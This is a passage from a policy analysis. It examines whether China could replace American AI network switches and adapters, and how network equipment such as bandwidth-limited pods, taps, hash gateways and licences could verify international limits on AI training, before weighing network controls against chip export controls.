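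A switch chip made on a 28-nanometer process would be a poor substitute. Broadcom's first Tomahawk, from 2014, used that process and switches 3.2 terabits per second, one thirty-second as much as Tomahawk 6. The 12.8-terabit Tomahawk 3 used a 16-nanometer process.

Chinese designers would therefore turn to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC has made 14-nanometer chips since 2019 and also makes 7-nanometer chips, including accelerators for Huawei. Its 7-nanometer capacity is scarce, so making switch chips could reduce the number of accelerators China produces, though only modestly. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator contains two large pieces of silicon, or dies. Suppose a 25.6-terabit switch chip needs as much silicon as one of them. If each accelerator had an 800-gigabit connection, a cluster of 8,192 accelerators would use 16,384 accelerator dies and 1,280 switch dies. Switches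 would then take about 7 percent of the silicon, or 4 percent with 400-gigabit connections.

China might not need 7-nanometer switch chips. If SMIC's 14-nanometer process is about as good as the one Broadcom used for Tomahawk 3, SMIC could make 12.8-terabit chips without taking capacity from the most advanced accelerators.

### The cost of smaller switches

At 800 gigabits per port, a 25.6-terabit chip supports only 32 ports, compared with 128 for a 102.4-terabit chip. By the fat-tree formula, two layers of the smaller switches can connect at most 512 machines. Connecting 8,192 machines takes three layers and 5 × 16² = 1,280 of the smaller switches, but only two layers and 192 of the larger ones.

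The table compares ways to connect 8,192 accelerators at 800 gigabits per second each. The figures are for networks in which every link is optical, including those to the leaf switches, and transceivers are counted in units of 800 gigabits. Designs with several planes divide each accelerator's bandwidth among separate networks.

| Switch chip | Ports | Planes | Layers | Switches | Transceivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
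| 102.4 Tb/s | 128 × 800 Gb/s | 1 | 2 | 192 | 32,768 |
| 51.2 Tb/s | 64 × 800 Gb/s | 1 | 3 | 640 | 49,152 |
| 25.6 Tb/s | 32 × 800 Gb/s | 1 | 3 | 1,280 | 49,152 |
| 25.6 Tb/s | 128 × 200 Gb/s | 4 | 2 | 768 | 32,768 |
| 12.8 Tb/s | 128 × 100 Gb/s | 8 | 2 | 1,536 | 32,768 |
| 3.2 Tb/s | 32 × 100 Gb/s | 8 | 3 | 10,240 | 49,152 |

The simplest design with 25.6-terabit chips needs 6.7 times as many switches as the American one and 16,384 more transceivers. At $1,200 each, the highest price that Wang and colleagues assume, those transceivers would cost about $20 million. If each smaller switch cost a quarter to half as much as a $40,000 Tomahawk 6 switch, the switches would add another $5 million to $18 million. The whole cluster would cost about $600 million at the $73,000 per accelerator estimated earlier for American sites. The extra switches and transceivers would therefore raise the total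 by 4 to 6 percent, which a government or large company that wanted the cluster would pay.

The extra power is of similar size, at about 5 percent of what the accelerators would draw. Using round figures of 15 watts for a transceiver, 500 watts for a small switch and 1,000 watts for a large one, the third layer and the additional switches would draw about 700 kilowatts. The accelerators would draw almost 14 megawatts if they used as much power as those in Nvidia's GB200 racks.

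A third layer of switches would add little latency. Araujo and colleagues measured a delay of 1.45 microseconds for crossing a spine, which means passing through two additional switches. A third layer puts two more switches on the longest routes, so it might add about as much again. That is negligible compared with a gradient exchange that lasts a tenth of a second, though it matters more when a model generates text and sends many small messages. Reliability could be a bigger problem, because with 50% more transceivers, more links fail, and one bad link can slow a whole training job.

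Splitting the network into four planes avoids most of these drawbacks. The network stays at two layers and needs no additional transceivers. It needs only four times as many switches as the American one, because the American switch chip has four times the capacity. This design works only if the Chinese switch chip can split its capacity into 128 ports and the adapters support several planes.

The gap widens for larger clusters. Connecting 100,000 accelerators at 800 gigabits each takes about 2,300 of the 102.4-terabit switches, arranged in four planes of two layers each. With 25.6-terabit switches, even a network of eight planes needs a third layer, and the total rises to about 15,600. But Chinese builders may not want 800 gigabits per accelerator, because slower accelerators produce less data to exchange each second. At 400 gigabits each, the same cluster would need half as many switches.

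The last row of the table is for a designer who had to use TSMC's 28-nanometer process and did no better than Broadcom did in 2014. Such a designer's network could work, but it would need more switches than accelerators, so switches would no longer be a small part of the budget.

### Huawei's supernodes

Chinese companies call a large scale-up system a supernode. Huawei's CloudMatrix384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators in 16 racks, whereas Nvidia's GB200 system has 72 GPUs in one rack. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, so its systems are the best evidence of what a company can build without Broadcom or Nvidia switches.

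Huawei's engineers described the network in a 2025 paper on running language models on CloudMatrix384. Each server has eight accelerators and seven small switch chips. Each of those seven chips connects to a separate plane of 16 switch chips in other racks. Every chip in this second layer has 48 ports, one per server, each running at 28 gigabytes per second. Its total capacity is about 10.8 terabits per second, less than half that of Centec's best chip and about a tenth that of Tomahawk 6.

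Huawei makes up for this by using many chips. The 48 servers contain 336 switch chips and the second layer another 112, a total of 448, or more than one per accelerator. A GB200 rack has one NVLink switch chip for every four GPUs. (The brokers' note that 中财网 summarized in August gives four to eight accelerators per switch for CloudMatrix384 and two other Chinese supernodes, probably because the brokers counted differently.) Huawei's switches let each accelerator send 392 gigabytes per second to any other, compared with 900 in a GB200 rack. The engineers found that bandwidth between servers was less than 3 percent lower than within one.

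CloudMatrix384 also uses optical links where Nvidia uses copper. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that each system contains 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per accelerator. It also estimated that the system draws about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as a GB200 rack, for 1.7 times the arithmetic speed. The accelerators account for most of the extra power. Few countries could build this way, but China makes most of the world's transceivers.

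In September 2025 Huawei announced that it had deployed more than 300 systems of this type at over 20 customers. If all were full size, they contained about 115,000 accelerators. Huawei's engineers also reported in 2025 that they had trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend accelerators, at 30 percent of the chips' peak speed. DeepSeek reached about 40 percent on its Nvidia cluster, but with a different model, so it is unclear whether the network explains the difference.

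Huawei's record is weaker evidence that China can manufacture everything it needs. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC in the Ascend 910B, the predecessor of the 910C. Huawei had evidently obtained it through another company. It is not publicly known who makes the supernodes' switch chips.

Later systems are much larger. The Atlas 950, which Huawei announced in September 2025 for delivery at the end of 2026, is supposed to join 8,192 accelerators at 2 terabytes per second each. According to Telecompaper's *Huawei introduces updated Stellar AI Network offering and NPO brand* (2026), Huawei used its conference a year later to introduce the SF9300, a switch with a two-layer design for UnifiedBus, its counterpart to NVLink. It also presented near-packaged optics, which sit beside the switch chip on the circuit board instead of in a module at the edge. This saves power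 by shortening the electrical signal's path.

| Product | Size or speed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Centec's 7 nm switch chips | 12.8 and 25.6 Tb/s | in volume use at customers by November 2026 |
| Centec's next switch chip | 51.2 Tb/s in the prototype | shown in July 2026; production expected after 2027 |
| ZTE Lingyun switch chip | for supernodes | presented; volume unknown |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 384 accelerators | more than 300 systems deployed by September 2025 |
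| Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 accelerators | announced for the end of 2026 |
| Huawei SF9300 switch | two-layer networks | announced in September 2026; volume unknown |

Other Chinese companies may not buy Huawei's network equipment. Alibaba and Tencent compete with Huawei in cloud computing and have their own supernode designs, which need switch chips. If American chips were unavailable, they would depend most on Centec or have to overcome their reluctance to depend on Huawei.

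### Adapters

Adapters are a smaller obstacle, because a Chinese accelerator may not need a separate one. In CloudMatrix384, each Ascend 910C connects directly to a second, scale-out network at up to 400 gigabits per second, using RDMA over Ethernet. The adapter's function is built into the accelerator, so an American ban on adapters would not affect such a system.

A ban would affect Chinese owners of Nvidia GPUs more, since most of their servers use Nvidia's ConnectX adapters. They could switch to Chinese adapters, which Huawei makes, Alibaba designs for its own cloud, and startups such as Jaguar Micro and Yusur sell with built-in processors. Fewer of these products have a public record in large training clusters, and an adapter that works well in ordinary cloud servers can still lose packets or slow down when thousands of accelerators send data at once. The 800-gigabit, multi-plane adapters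 that would make the best use of small switches are the hardest to replace.

### Networks with fewer switches

A country short of switch chips can also choose a network that needs fewer of them. Google's pods join thousands of accelerators in a torus without packet switches, which requires a router on every accelerator chip. The router has to be part of the chip's design, so this option is open to Chinese companies that design their own accelerators but not to owners of Nvidia GPUs.

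A torus of 8,192 accelerators, arranged 16 × 16 × 32, would need only six links per accelerator. But its longest route would take 32 hops, whereas a message in a three-layer fat tree passes through at most five switches. The longer routes would hardly slow an all-reduce, but they would slow the exchange between experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

In 2025, Huawei's engineers proposed a compromise called UB-Mesh. Each rack has eight boards with eight accelerators each. Every accelerator links directly to the other seven on its board and to the seven in the same position on the other boards, so it can reach any other in the rack in at most two hops. Sixteen racks connect to one another in the same pattern to form a pod of 1,024 accelerators. The design needs switches mainly to join pods. The engineers calculate that it uses 98 percent fewer high-radix switches and 93 percent fewer optical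 modules than a fat tree, and trains models only a few percent more slowly. These are a manufacturer's estimates for its own design, but even if the true savings were half as large, a shortage of high-radix switches would be much less of a constraint.

### Stockpiles and installed equipment

An export ban would not affect the switches that China already has. If the SASAC survey is roughly right, state data centers alone contain many Broadcom switches, and private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance have also bought them. Owners can move these switches from ordinary work to AI clusters, since the same switch models work for both, and replace them with Chinese ones. State data centers that followed SASAC's guidance would free some Broadcom switches for other users.

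New switches would also be cheap to stockpile. About 6,100 switches with 51.2-terabit chips can connect 131,072 accelerators at 800 gigabits each in eight planes. At $20,000 each, the switches would cost about $120 million, while the accelerators would cost billions. A buyer could also store only the chips and build the switches later. Huawei stockpiled large numbers of foreign chips in 2019 and 2020, before American restrictions took full effect. The size of China's current stock of switch chips is unknown.

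The worldwide shortage makes hoarding harder for now, because a Chinese company that ordered extra chips after hearing of a planned ban might not receive them before it took effect. A ban would be most effective if the United States imposed it without warning during a shortage, and least effective if the government spent a year consulting the public first.

Stockpiles also run down as switches and transceivers fail and clusters grow, and after a few years the stockpiled chips are two generations old. But a stockpile only has to last until Chinese production is large enough, and Centec already sells 25.6-terabit chips.

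### China's hold over Nvidia

China has some legal leverage over Nvidia, one of the main American suppliers. Nvidia needed approval from China's State Administration for Market Regulation for its $7 billion purchase of Mellanox in 2020. The regulator set seven conditions and kept two of them secret, according to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US* (2026). The public conditions require Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers with its accelerators and Mellanox's network products on fair terms.

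An American control on network equipment could force Nvidia to break that promise. The regulator began investigating Nvidia's compliance in December 2024, a week after the United States tightened its chip controls, and announced in September 2025 that a preliminary inquiry had found violations. Chinese law allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's annual sales. That November the White House announced that China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, but it is unclear whether the regulator has formally closed this one. The regulator could presumably open another if Nvidia stopped selling switches and adapters.

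In December 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, disclosed that Nvidia had also agreed not to move critical technology to the United States, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*. He did not specify the technology or say whether the commitment still applies, and Reuters could not establish whether it was one of the two secret conditions. If the commitment covers switch and adapter designs that Nvidia's engineers develop in Israel, it could limit how far American export law applies to them. Nvidia declined to comment.

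This leverage has limits. The Mellanox conditions bind Nvidia but not Broadcom, whose chips China uses most. A threat to punish Nvidia in the Chinese market also weakens as that market shrinks, and China itself has barred Nvidia's products from state data centers. China's dominance in transceivers gives it a stronger means of retaliation.

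## Could network equipment enforce or verify limits inside a data center?

Withholding switches from a country works only until that country can make enough of its own. But network equipment could also be used to check whether data centers are keeping to limits on AI training that their owners have agreed to. If the links between groups of accelerators are slow, an inspector who can enter the building and check the cables could have fairly good evidence that nobody is training a very large model on them. Nobody has yet demonstrated a method that would work against a government determined to cheat.

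*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, five of which include limits on bandwidth or latency. Aaron Scher helped write two of the five, so they are not fully independent. A US executive order of October 2023 also required cloud companies to report clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The order relied on the companies' own figures, and a later order revoked it in January 2025.

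### Slow links between pods

The most detailed proposal, by Scher and Thiergart, would divide a data center into pods of 128 accelerators, much smaller than Google's TPU pods. Links inside a pod would run at 400 gigabits per second or more, and links between pods at 1 megabit per second, 400,000 times slower. They chose 128 because Meta used groups of that size to train Llama 3.1, and because inference becomes more efficient as pods grow to roughly that size. Under a different agreement, pods of only four accelerators could make even running the largest models inefficient.

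Scher and Thiergart derive the 1-megabit figure from the Llama run, in which each pod had to send 131 gigabytes of gradients per second. They assume that a developer could cut this 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes per second, by synchronizing a hundredth as often and compressing the data a hundredfold. They want training to take about 100 times as long as it would with fast links, so they divide by roughly 100 again and get 125 kilobytes, or 1 megabit, per second. Text inference, which needs up to 85 kilobytes per second, would just fit within that limit.

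The 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart assume seems about right for now, since Covenant-72B's infrequent, compressed updates achieve a reduction of about 4,400-fold. But a reduction 100 times larger than they assume would cancel the intended slowdown.

They also consider an owner who claims to be running inference on 128 pods but is really using them as 128 pipeline-parallel stages of one enormous model. If the model passes 5,000 numbers of 16 bits per token from stage to stage, a 1-megabit link can carry 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. The Llama run processed about 2.6 million tokens per second, so this method would be about 2,000 times slower even with compression.

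Inspectors would need to be able to see whether the equipment between pods was on its slow or its fast setting. They would visit at random and rely on security cameras between visits. Someone would also have to monitor the supply of approved cables, in case a supposedly slow cable was actually faster. The inspectors would not need to see the owner's code, data or model, which makes the proposal easier for an AI company to accept than most alternatives.

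At 1 megabit per second, loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast transfers occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. This exception could matter more than the limit, because a 400-gigabit link can carry all 812 gigabytes of the model in 16 seconds, while a 1-megabit link carries only 21.6 gigabytes in two days. Pods could also use these fast transfers to exchange training updates, although at Llama's pace they would train separately for about 28,000 steps between exchanges, compared with 500 in the DiLoCo experiments. A safer rule would allow fast transfers only into the pod, because loading a model only requires data to move in, while training across pods requires it to move both ways.

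The scheme depends on the slow link being the only way for data to leave a pod. A wireless connection as fast as a 5G phone's, about 500 megabits per second, could support some distributed training, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. Inspectors would also have to account for every cable. Nvidia's design for 9,216 GPUs includes 4,608 adapters for storage and management, which could also carry gradients.

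Owners could divide an existing cluster into pods by disconnecting cables, but the size of the pods would depend on the wiring. In DeepSeek's eight-plane network, disconnecting the spine switches would leave pods of up to 256 GPUs. Reducing them to 128 GPUs would also require moving cables at the leaf switches.

Scher and Thiergart think the mechanism could be ready in less than two years, but they call their numbers illustrative and have several doubts:

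- As algorithms improve, a single pod may become enough to train a dangerous model.
- Developers may come to spend most of their computing power on generating training data, which is a form of inference and would continue at nearly full speed.
- Images, audio and video may not fit through the slow links.
- A country that left the agreement could quickly restore the fast links.

### A test on four GPUs

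In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each. Software on each server measured the traffic between them and raised an alarm above 1 megabyte per second, eight times Scher and Thiergart's limit. Training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes per second, which is below the alarm threshold but more than five times Scher and Thiergart's limit. Video generation needed more computation per request than image generation but produced less traffic.

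They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, synchronizing every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it came in bursts of up to 200 megabytes per second, which set off the alarm.

A hard limit of 1 megabyte per second would have slowed this run considerably, because sending its 100 gigabytes would have taken about 28 hours. Judging by its traffic, the original run must have lasted around an hour and a half. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test compression, but if the developer had also compressed the updates a hundredfold, sending them would have taken only 17 minutes. A developer who combined the two methods could probably still train a model this small under that limit.

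Another difficulty is that faster accelerators also increase the traffic that inference needs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 current GPUs running DeepSeek's R1 model could handle around 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At two bytes per token, the group would need 1.4 megabytes per second, which is more than their own limit and 11 times Scher and Thiergart's. By the same rough figures, training the model with 10,000-fold less communication would need about 13 megabytes per second in each direction. A limit just high enough for inference would therefore slow training about ninefold rather than a hundredfold. Compressing the text could restore most of the gap. Scher and Thiergart think less than one bit per token is achievable, which would reduce the inference traffic to under 90 kilobytes per second.

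Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their version is trivial to fool, because the owner controls the computers that do the measuring. They report that a group called Amodo has built a prototype that limits bandwidth with adapters that have their own processors, like Nvidia's BlueField, which separates the limit from the server's main software. They also note that Anthropic limits outgoing traffic to make its models harder to steal. This is an easier use of bandwidth limits, because Anthropic is protecting itself and has no reason to cheat.

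### Limits inside the accelerator

A limit in the accelerator itself would depend less on inspecting cables. A 2024 report from the research organization RAND, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, proposed the "fixed set", a group of accelerators that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how it could work. Each chip would be authorized to connect only to the others in its set. A protected component called a root of trust would check the chip's firmware and connections, and the chip would stop working if the check found an unauthorized change.

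They also describe an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can connect to. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data. A regulator can raise or lower the cap later. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests a stricter version, in which two chips can communicate only with explicit permission from an outside authority.

These limits would stay with a chip even if someone resold or smuggled it. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets and bandwidth limits among the features the United States could require in exported chips. But existing accelerators lack the necessary protection. Nvidia's H100 has counters for NVLink traffic, but they were meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak protection against an owner who wants to cheat. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need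 18 months to 4 years to develop secure controls, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread.

Repairs are also a problem for fixed sets. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate from Meta's Llama 3 training that a large cluster has one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a set of 128 accelerators would have one about every 16 days. Not every failure requires a new accelerator, but technicians would need a secure way to add replacements to a set, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question.

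Fixed sets are as vulnerable to low-communication training as slow cables are, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends using fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computing. O'Gara and colleagues add that a few compromised devices might be enough to link supposedly separate sets. An inspector therefore could not assume that evasion would require altering every chip.

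### What each network device can observe

An adapter handles the traffic of one server or accelerator and cannot monitor its neighbors' traffic. But some adapters can observe more than traffic. NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions* describes security software for BlueField adapters that reads parts of a server's memory to detect attacks. An inspector could learn a great deal from such a device, so an owner might refuse to install one that the inspector controlled.

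A packet switch handles traffic from many machines and can count the bytes and read the addresses. But it has information only about the devices connected directly to it, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, so estimating a cluster's size requires combining records from many switches. In DeepSeek's eight-plane network, each leaf switch carries the InfiniBand traffic of only one of a server's eight GPUs, and none of the NVLink traffic.

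Encryption hides the contents of packets but not how many there are or when they pass, and it usually leaves the addresses readable. A bandwidth limit therefore works just as well on encrypted traffic. Volume and timing can also help identify training. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against owners who disguise their work.

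| Device | What it can observe | What it can restrict | Effect of encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | traffic of one server or accelerator | speed, and which machines it communicates with | hides contents, unless the adapter does the encrypting |
| Packet switch | volume, timing and addresses of all traffic through it | speed and routes | hides contents |
| Optical circuit switch | which fibers it connects | which fibers it connects, but not their speed | none |

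Encryption can also enforce a limit. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that accelerators could encrypt everything they send to one another and a regulator could control which chips receive the keys. Chips without a shared key could not work together, even if someone connected them with a fast cable. The H100 can already encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor, but NVLink would probably need similar hardware.

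### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, for instance with a passive splitter that diverts some of the light. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tapping the connections between servers, racks or pods and recording random samples, which inspectors could compare with the work the owner declared. Taps between servers are easier to fit than taps on the links between individual chips, such as NVLink, which would be very difficult. If accelerators encrypt their traffic, the samples are useless without the keys.

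Inspectors would have to sample the traffic because there is too much to record. A hundred thousand accelerators with 400-gigabit adapters can send up to 5 petabytes per second. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that optical taps inside a data center would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent as much as the site, or $90 million to $660 million for a $44 billion site. Much less data crosses the boundary between a data center and the outside world, and taps there would cost less than 0.01 percent as much as the site.

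Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that all data entering or leaving the accelerators must pass through. For each group of packets, the gateway computes a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the full records. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to send the matching records to a secure facility, which repeats the calculations and checks that they produce the same results. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

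The design is meant to avoid any processor that both sides have to trust. A splitter on the inspector's cable gives the owner a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the owner can confirm that it contains only hashes. The gateway also overwrites parts of the packet headers where someone could hide a message, using random numbers that the two sides generate together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway then releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a message.

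If the data center encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway hashes the encrypted version. The owner stores the keys with the records, and the secure facility uses them after the session ends.

A model's answers could still carry hidden data. Repeated calculations on AI chips can differ slightly, so the checks have to tolerate small deviations, which leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. With 200,000 GPUs each generating 2,000 tokens per second, that amounts to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes the owner controls all the answers. Software that makes calculations exactly repeatable would shrink this channel, and DeepSeek has published such software for its V4 model.

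The gateway also cannot detect secret training whose results stay in the building. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps on the internal network to detect it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo and another group, Ulyssean, have built prototypes of physical taps. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway, but they argue that faster hardware for each part already exists. Their software simulation ran at 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically runs at 100 gigabits per second.

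### Licences in adapters and switches

Firmware, the built-in software that runs a device, could enforce a limit without an inspector on site. The think tank CNAS (2024) proposes that AI chips should need a licence key to work fully, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. It notes that some commercial hardware already uses such licences. Switches and adapters could use the same mechanism to limit their speed or the machines they connect. If a licence expired, the cluster would lose its fast network, but each server could continue working alone.

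Data center operators can already buy products that divide a network in this way. Netris (2026) sells software that uses BlueField adapters to keep cloud customers' traffic apart, down to single GPUs within a server. The operator controls the software and can move the boundaries at any time, so a regulator would need a version the operator could not change.

Even a secure licence would be a crude limit on training. It could limit the number and speed of a switch's ports, but a switch has no information about the size of the whole cluster, so a builder could compensate by adding more switches. The limit would also affect storage and other ordinary traffic. Cloud companies that run the open-source system SONiC on their switches could remove a check built into it, so the check would have to be in the switch chip or its lowest-level firmware. A few American designers could add it to most new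 switch chips sold outside China, but Huawei and Centec would have no reason to do the same.

Manufacturers might be able to add licences to existing equipment through firmware updates. However, owners would have to install the updates, and older devices may lack the hardware to stop someone from restoring the previous firmware.

### Optical circuit switches as evidence

In a TPU pod, the settings of the optical circuit switches show which 64-chip blocks are joined into one machine, called a slice, though none of the proposals above uses those settings as evidence. An inspector with a reliable record of them could tell how large each slice was without learning anything about the data. The switches could also enforce a limit. Scher and Thiergart propose a 128-chip pod, which is exactly two blocks, and Google could divide a whole TPU pod into such pairs without moving a cable.

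The mirror settings would not reveal that one job was using several slices. Google trained its PaLM model on two TPU v4 pods for 50 days, according to a news report reposted on SemiWiki. The pods exchanged data over the ordinary data center network, so a record of the mirror settings would have shown two separate machines. An inspector would therefore need to limit or monitor that network too.

The mirrors can also move in milliseconds, so a photograph or an occasional visit would show little about their positions at other times. A continuous log would be better, but it would come from the owner's software unless the inspector installed separate sensors on the fibers. A robotic patch panel would be easier to verify because it holds its position without power. An inspector could check the fibers, disconnect the power and seal the cabinet.

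### Readiness and trust

Ansari argues that controls on AI hardware should aim to make tampering visible, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material, because no device is completely tamper-proof. This approach suits cables and switch cabinets fairly well, since inspectors can seal them and look for damage. But a broken seal shows only that someone opened a cabinet, so the other parties to an agreement would still have to find out why and decide how to respond.

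| Approach | Status in 2026 | Can existing sites use it? | Who must trust whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow links between pods | small prototypes | yes, with changes to cables and switches | The inspector trusts the seals, cameras and searches for hidden links. The owner admits inspectors. |
| Fixed set or adjustable cap in accelerators | concept | mostly no | The regulator trusts the chipmaker. The owner trusts whoever controls authorization. |
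| Taps between servers | prototypes | yes, in stages | Both sides trust the taps and the handling of samples. |
| Gateway that records hashes | design and software simulation | yes | Neither side relies on the other's processors. The inspector trusts that data has no other way out. |
| Licences in adapters or switches | concept, though network isolation software is on sale | perhaps, through firmware updates | The regulator trusts the manufacturer. The owner trusts whoever issues the licences. |
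| Optical circuit switch settings | concept, though the switches are in use | only sites with these switches | The inspector trusts the record of the settings. |

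## Could controls on network equipment replace controls on AI chips?

Controls on network equipment could supplement controls on AI chips, but they would be a poor replacement. If the United States restricted only switches and adapters, Chinese companies could buy American accelerators in bulk and run trained models on them almost unhindered. They could also connect the accelerators with Chinese switches at modest extra cost. Requiring licences for switches would be more useful as an addition to chip controls, because it would also affect clusters of Chinese accelerators, which chip controls mostly don't cover. Nobody appears to have proposed a full replacement in a bill, a think-tank paper or a comment to the Commerce Department, so the case for one has to be inferred from the evidence about each device.

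### Five conditions for a useful control

According to Ansari, computing power is attractive to regulate for three reasons. Large training runs are detectable because they use a lot of electricity, governments can deny buyers the best chips, and operations can be counted.

For a control on a single component to work, large-scale AI must need the component, and the restricted country must find it hard to replace. Officials must be able to distinguish its AI uses from ordinary commercial ones and trace it after sale. A large purchase should also be a sign that someone is developing the most capable models, the activity that worries officials here.

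| Condition | Accelerators | Switch chips | Adapters | Optical circuit switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Yes, for all large-scale AI | For large training runs, but not for most inference | For most clusters, but some accelerators have the function built in | No; fixed cables or packet switches can do the job |
| Hard to replace | Yes | Partly; China's best volume chip has a quarter of the capacity | Partly for Nvidia GPUs, hardly for Huawei's accelerators | No; makers need no advanced chip factory |
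| Separable from ordinary commerce | Mostly; few people buy the best ones for anything else | No; ordinary data centers use the same models | Partly; few ordinary servers need the fastest ones | Partly; there are few buyers, but some use them in general networks |
| Traceable after sale | Partly; licences leave records, but smugglers evade them | No; chips pass through many companies | No; they are small and numerous | Partly; there are few suppliers, and a pod needs only dozens |
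| Tied to the activity | Partly; they train models but also run them | Partly; large training runs need many, but so do ordinary clouds | Partly, for the same reason | Hardly; a large run can do without them |

Accelerators and switches differ most in how easily China can replace them. David Feith, a former American official, cites estimates for 2026 of 6.89 million American accelerators and 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300, a ratio of at least 43 to 1. Feith supports strict controls, and his figure leaves out China's other chip designers, but including them would still leave a large gap. For switches, using chips from China's Centec instead of Broadcom's would add roughly 5 percent to the cost of a cluster of 8,192 accelerators.

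Accelerators are also easier to separate from ordinary goods than switches, which have no dividing line like the one between data center chips and consumer chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how the American rules concentrate on data center chips and spare consumer products such as gaming chips, although faster gaming chips are eroding that distinction.

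Switches would be difficult to trace from the start. Customers take delivery of most Broadcom products in Penang, Malaysia, according to the *Segment Information* in the company's accounts, and the products then go wherever each customer wants them. Congress is considering ways to verify the location of AI chips. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the government assess security mechanisms for this purpose. Similar proposals for switches are hard to find.

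Smuggling could also undermine a control on switches more easily than one on accelerators, because each smuggled switch connects about 43 accelerators. An April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP on China's access to AI technology describes an indictment over $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers diverted to China. All the Tomahawk 6 switches for a cluster of 131,072 accelerators would cost about $123 million at $40,000 each, or a twentieth of that amount. A level of smuggling that officials could tolerate for accelerators might therefore make a switch control useless.

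The committee also describes smugglers who put a fictitious brand name on Nvidia GPUs and declared them as "adapters", though it is unclear whether this meant network adapters. Smugglers can hide goods that need a licence by declaring them as something that doesn't. Requiring a licence for adapters would make that label less useful, but smugglers could choose another.

### The case for replacing chip controls

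A switch control could apply to clusters of any kind of accelerator. Chip controls do not affect the accelerators that Huawei makes in China or those that Chinese companies already own. If those companies needed Broadcom switches to connect their accelerators, the United States could limit the size of their clusters. Huawei has its own switches, so the rule would mainly affect Alibaba, Tencent and other companies that have relied on Broadcom.

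Few companies design switch chips, which would make such a rule practical to enforce. But the supply of advanced accelerators is at least as concentrated, which weakens the case for replacing chip controls.

A third advantage is that BIS would not have to revise the rule for each new accelerator. It changed its chip thresholds once because chips with slower links trained models nearly as well, and it later dealt separately with Nvidia's H20 and H200. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes rapid growth in both the computing and memory performance of Nvidia's chips. A fixed limit on network bandwidth would tend to get stricter as accelerators improved, because a faster accelerator finishes its calculations sooner and then has to wait for data.

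But as ordinary networks adopted faster switches, BIS would eventually have to raise a fixed limit to avoid restricting them. Training methods that need little communication between chips would also make the limit less effective.

The main appeal of controlling switches instead of chips is that it would not block many legitimate uses. A hospital or small company in China could buy a server with eight of the best GPUs and run models on it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls export controls a blunt instrument because they also block such uses. It notes that in 2023 BIS asked the public for technical ways to stop restricted chips from "being used in conjunction with large numbers of other such items" to train dangerous models. That request is the closest thing to official support for the idea, but BIS was asking about limits on chips it already controlled and did not suggest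 dropping those controls.

American chip companies might welcome replacing chip controls with network controls. In its August 2026 forecast, NVIDIA assumed no revenue from data center accelerators in China, so it would have a market to regain. The Congressional Research Service reports that some stakeholders want to remove controls on advanced chips to help American companies compete and possibly to keep Chinese buyers dependent on them. A switch control could be a compromise for those who hold this view but still worry about very large training runs, though there is no sign that they have proposed it.

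### What a switch-only control would miss

Controls on network equipment alone would leave inference almost entirely unrestricted, along with the part of reinforcement learning that generates attempts at tasks. If officials worry about how Chinese companies or the Chinese military could use capable models, and not only about who trains them, unrestricted accelerator sales would give up most of what the chip controls protect.

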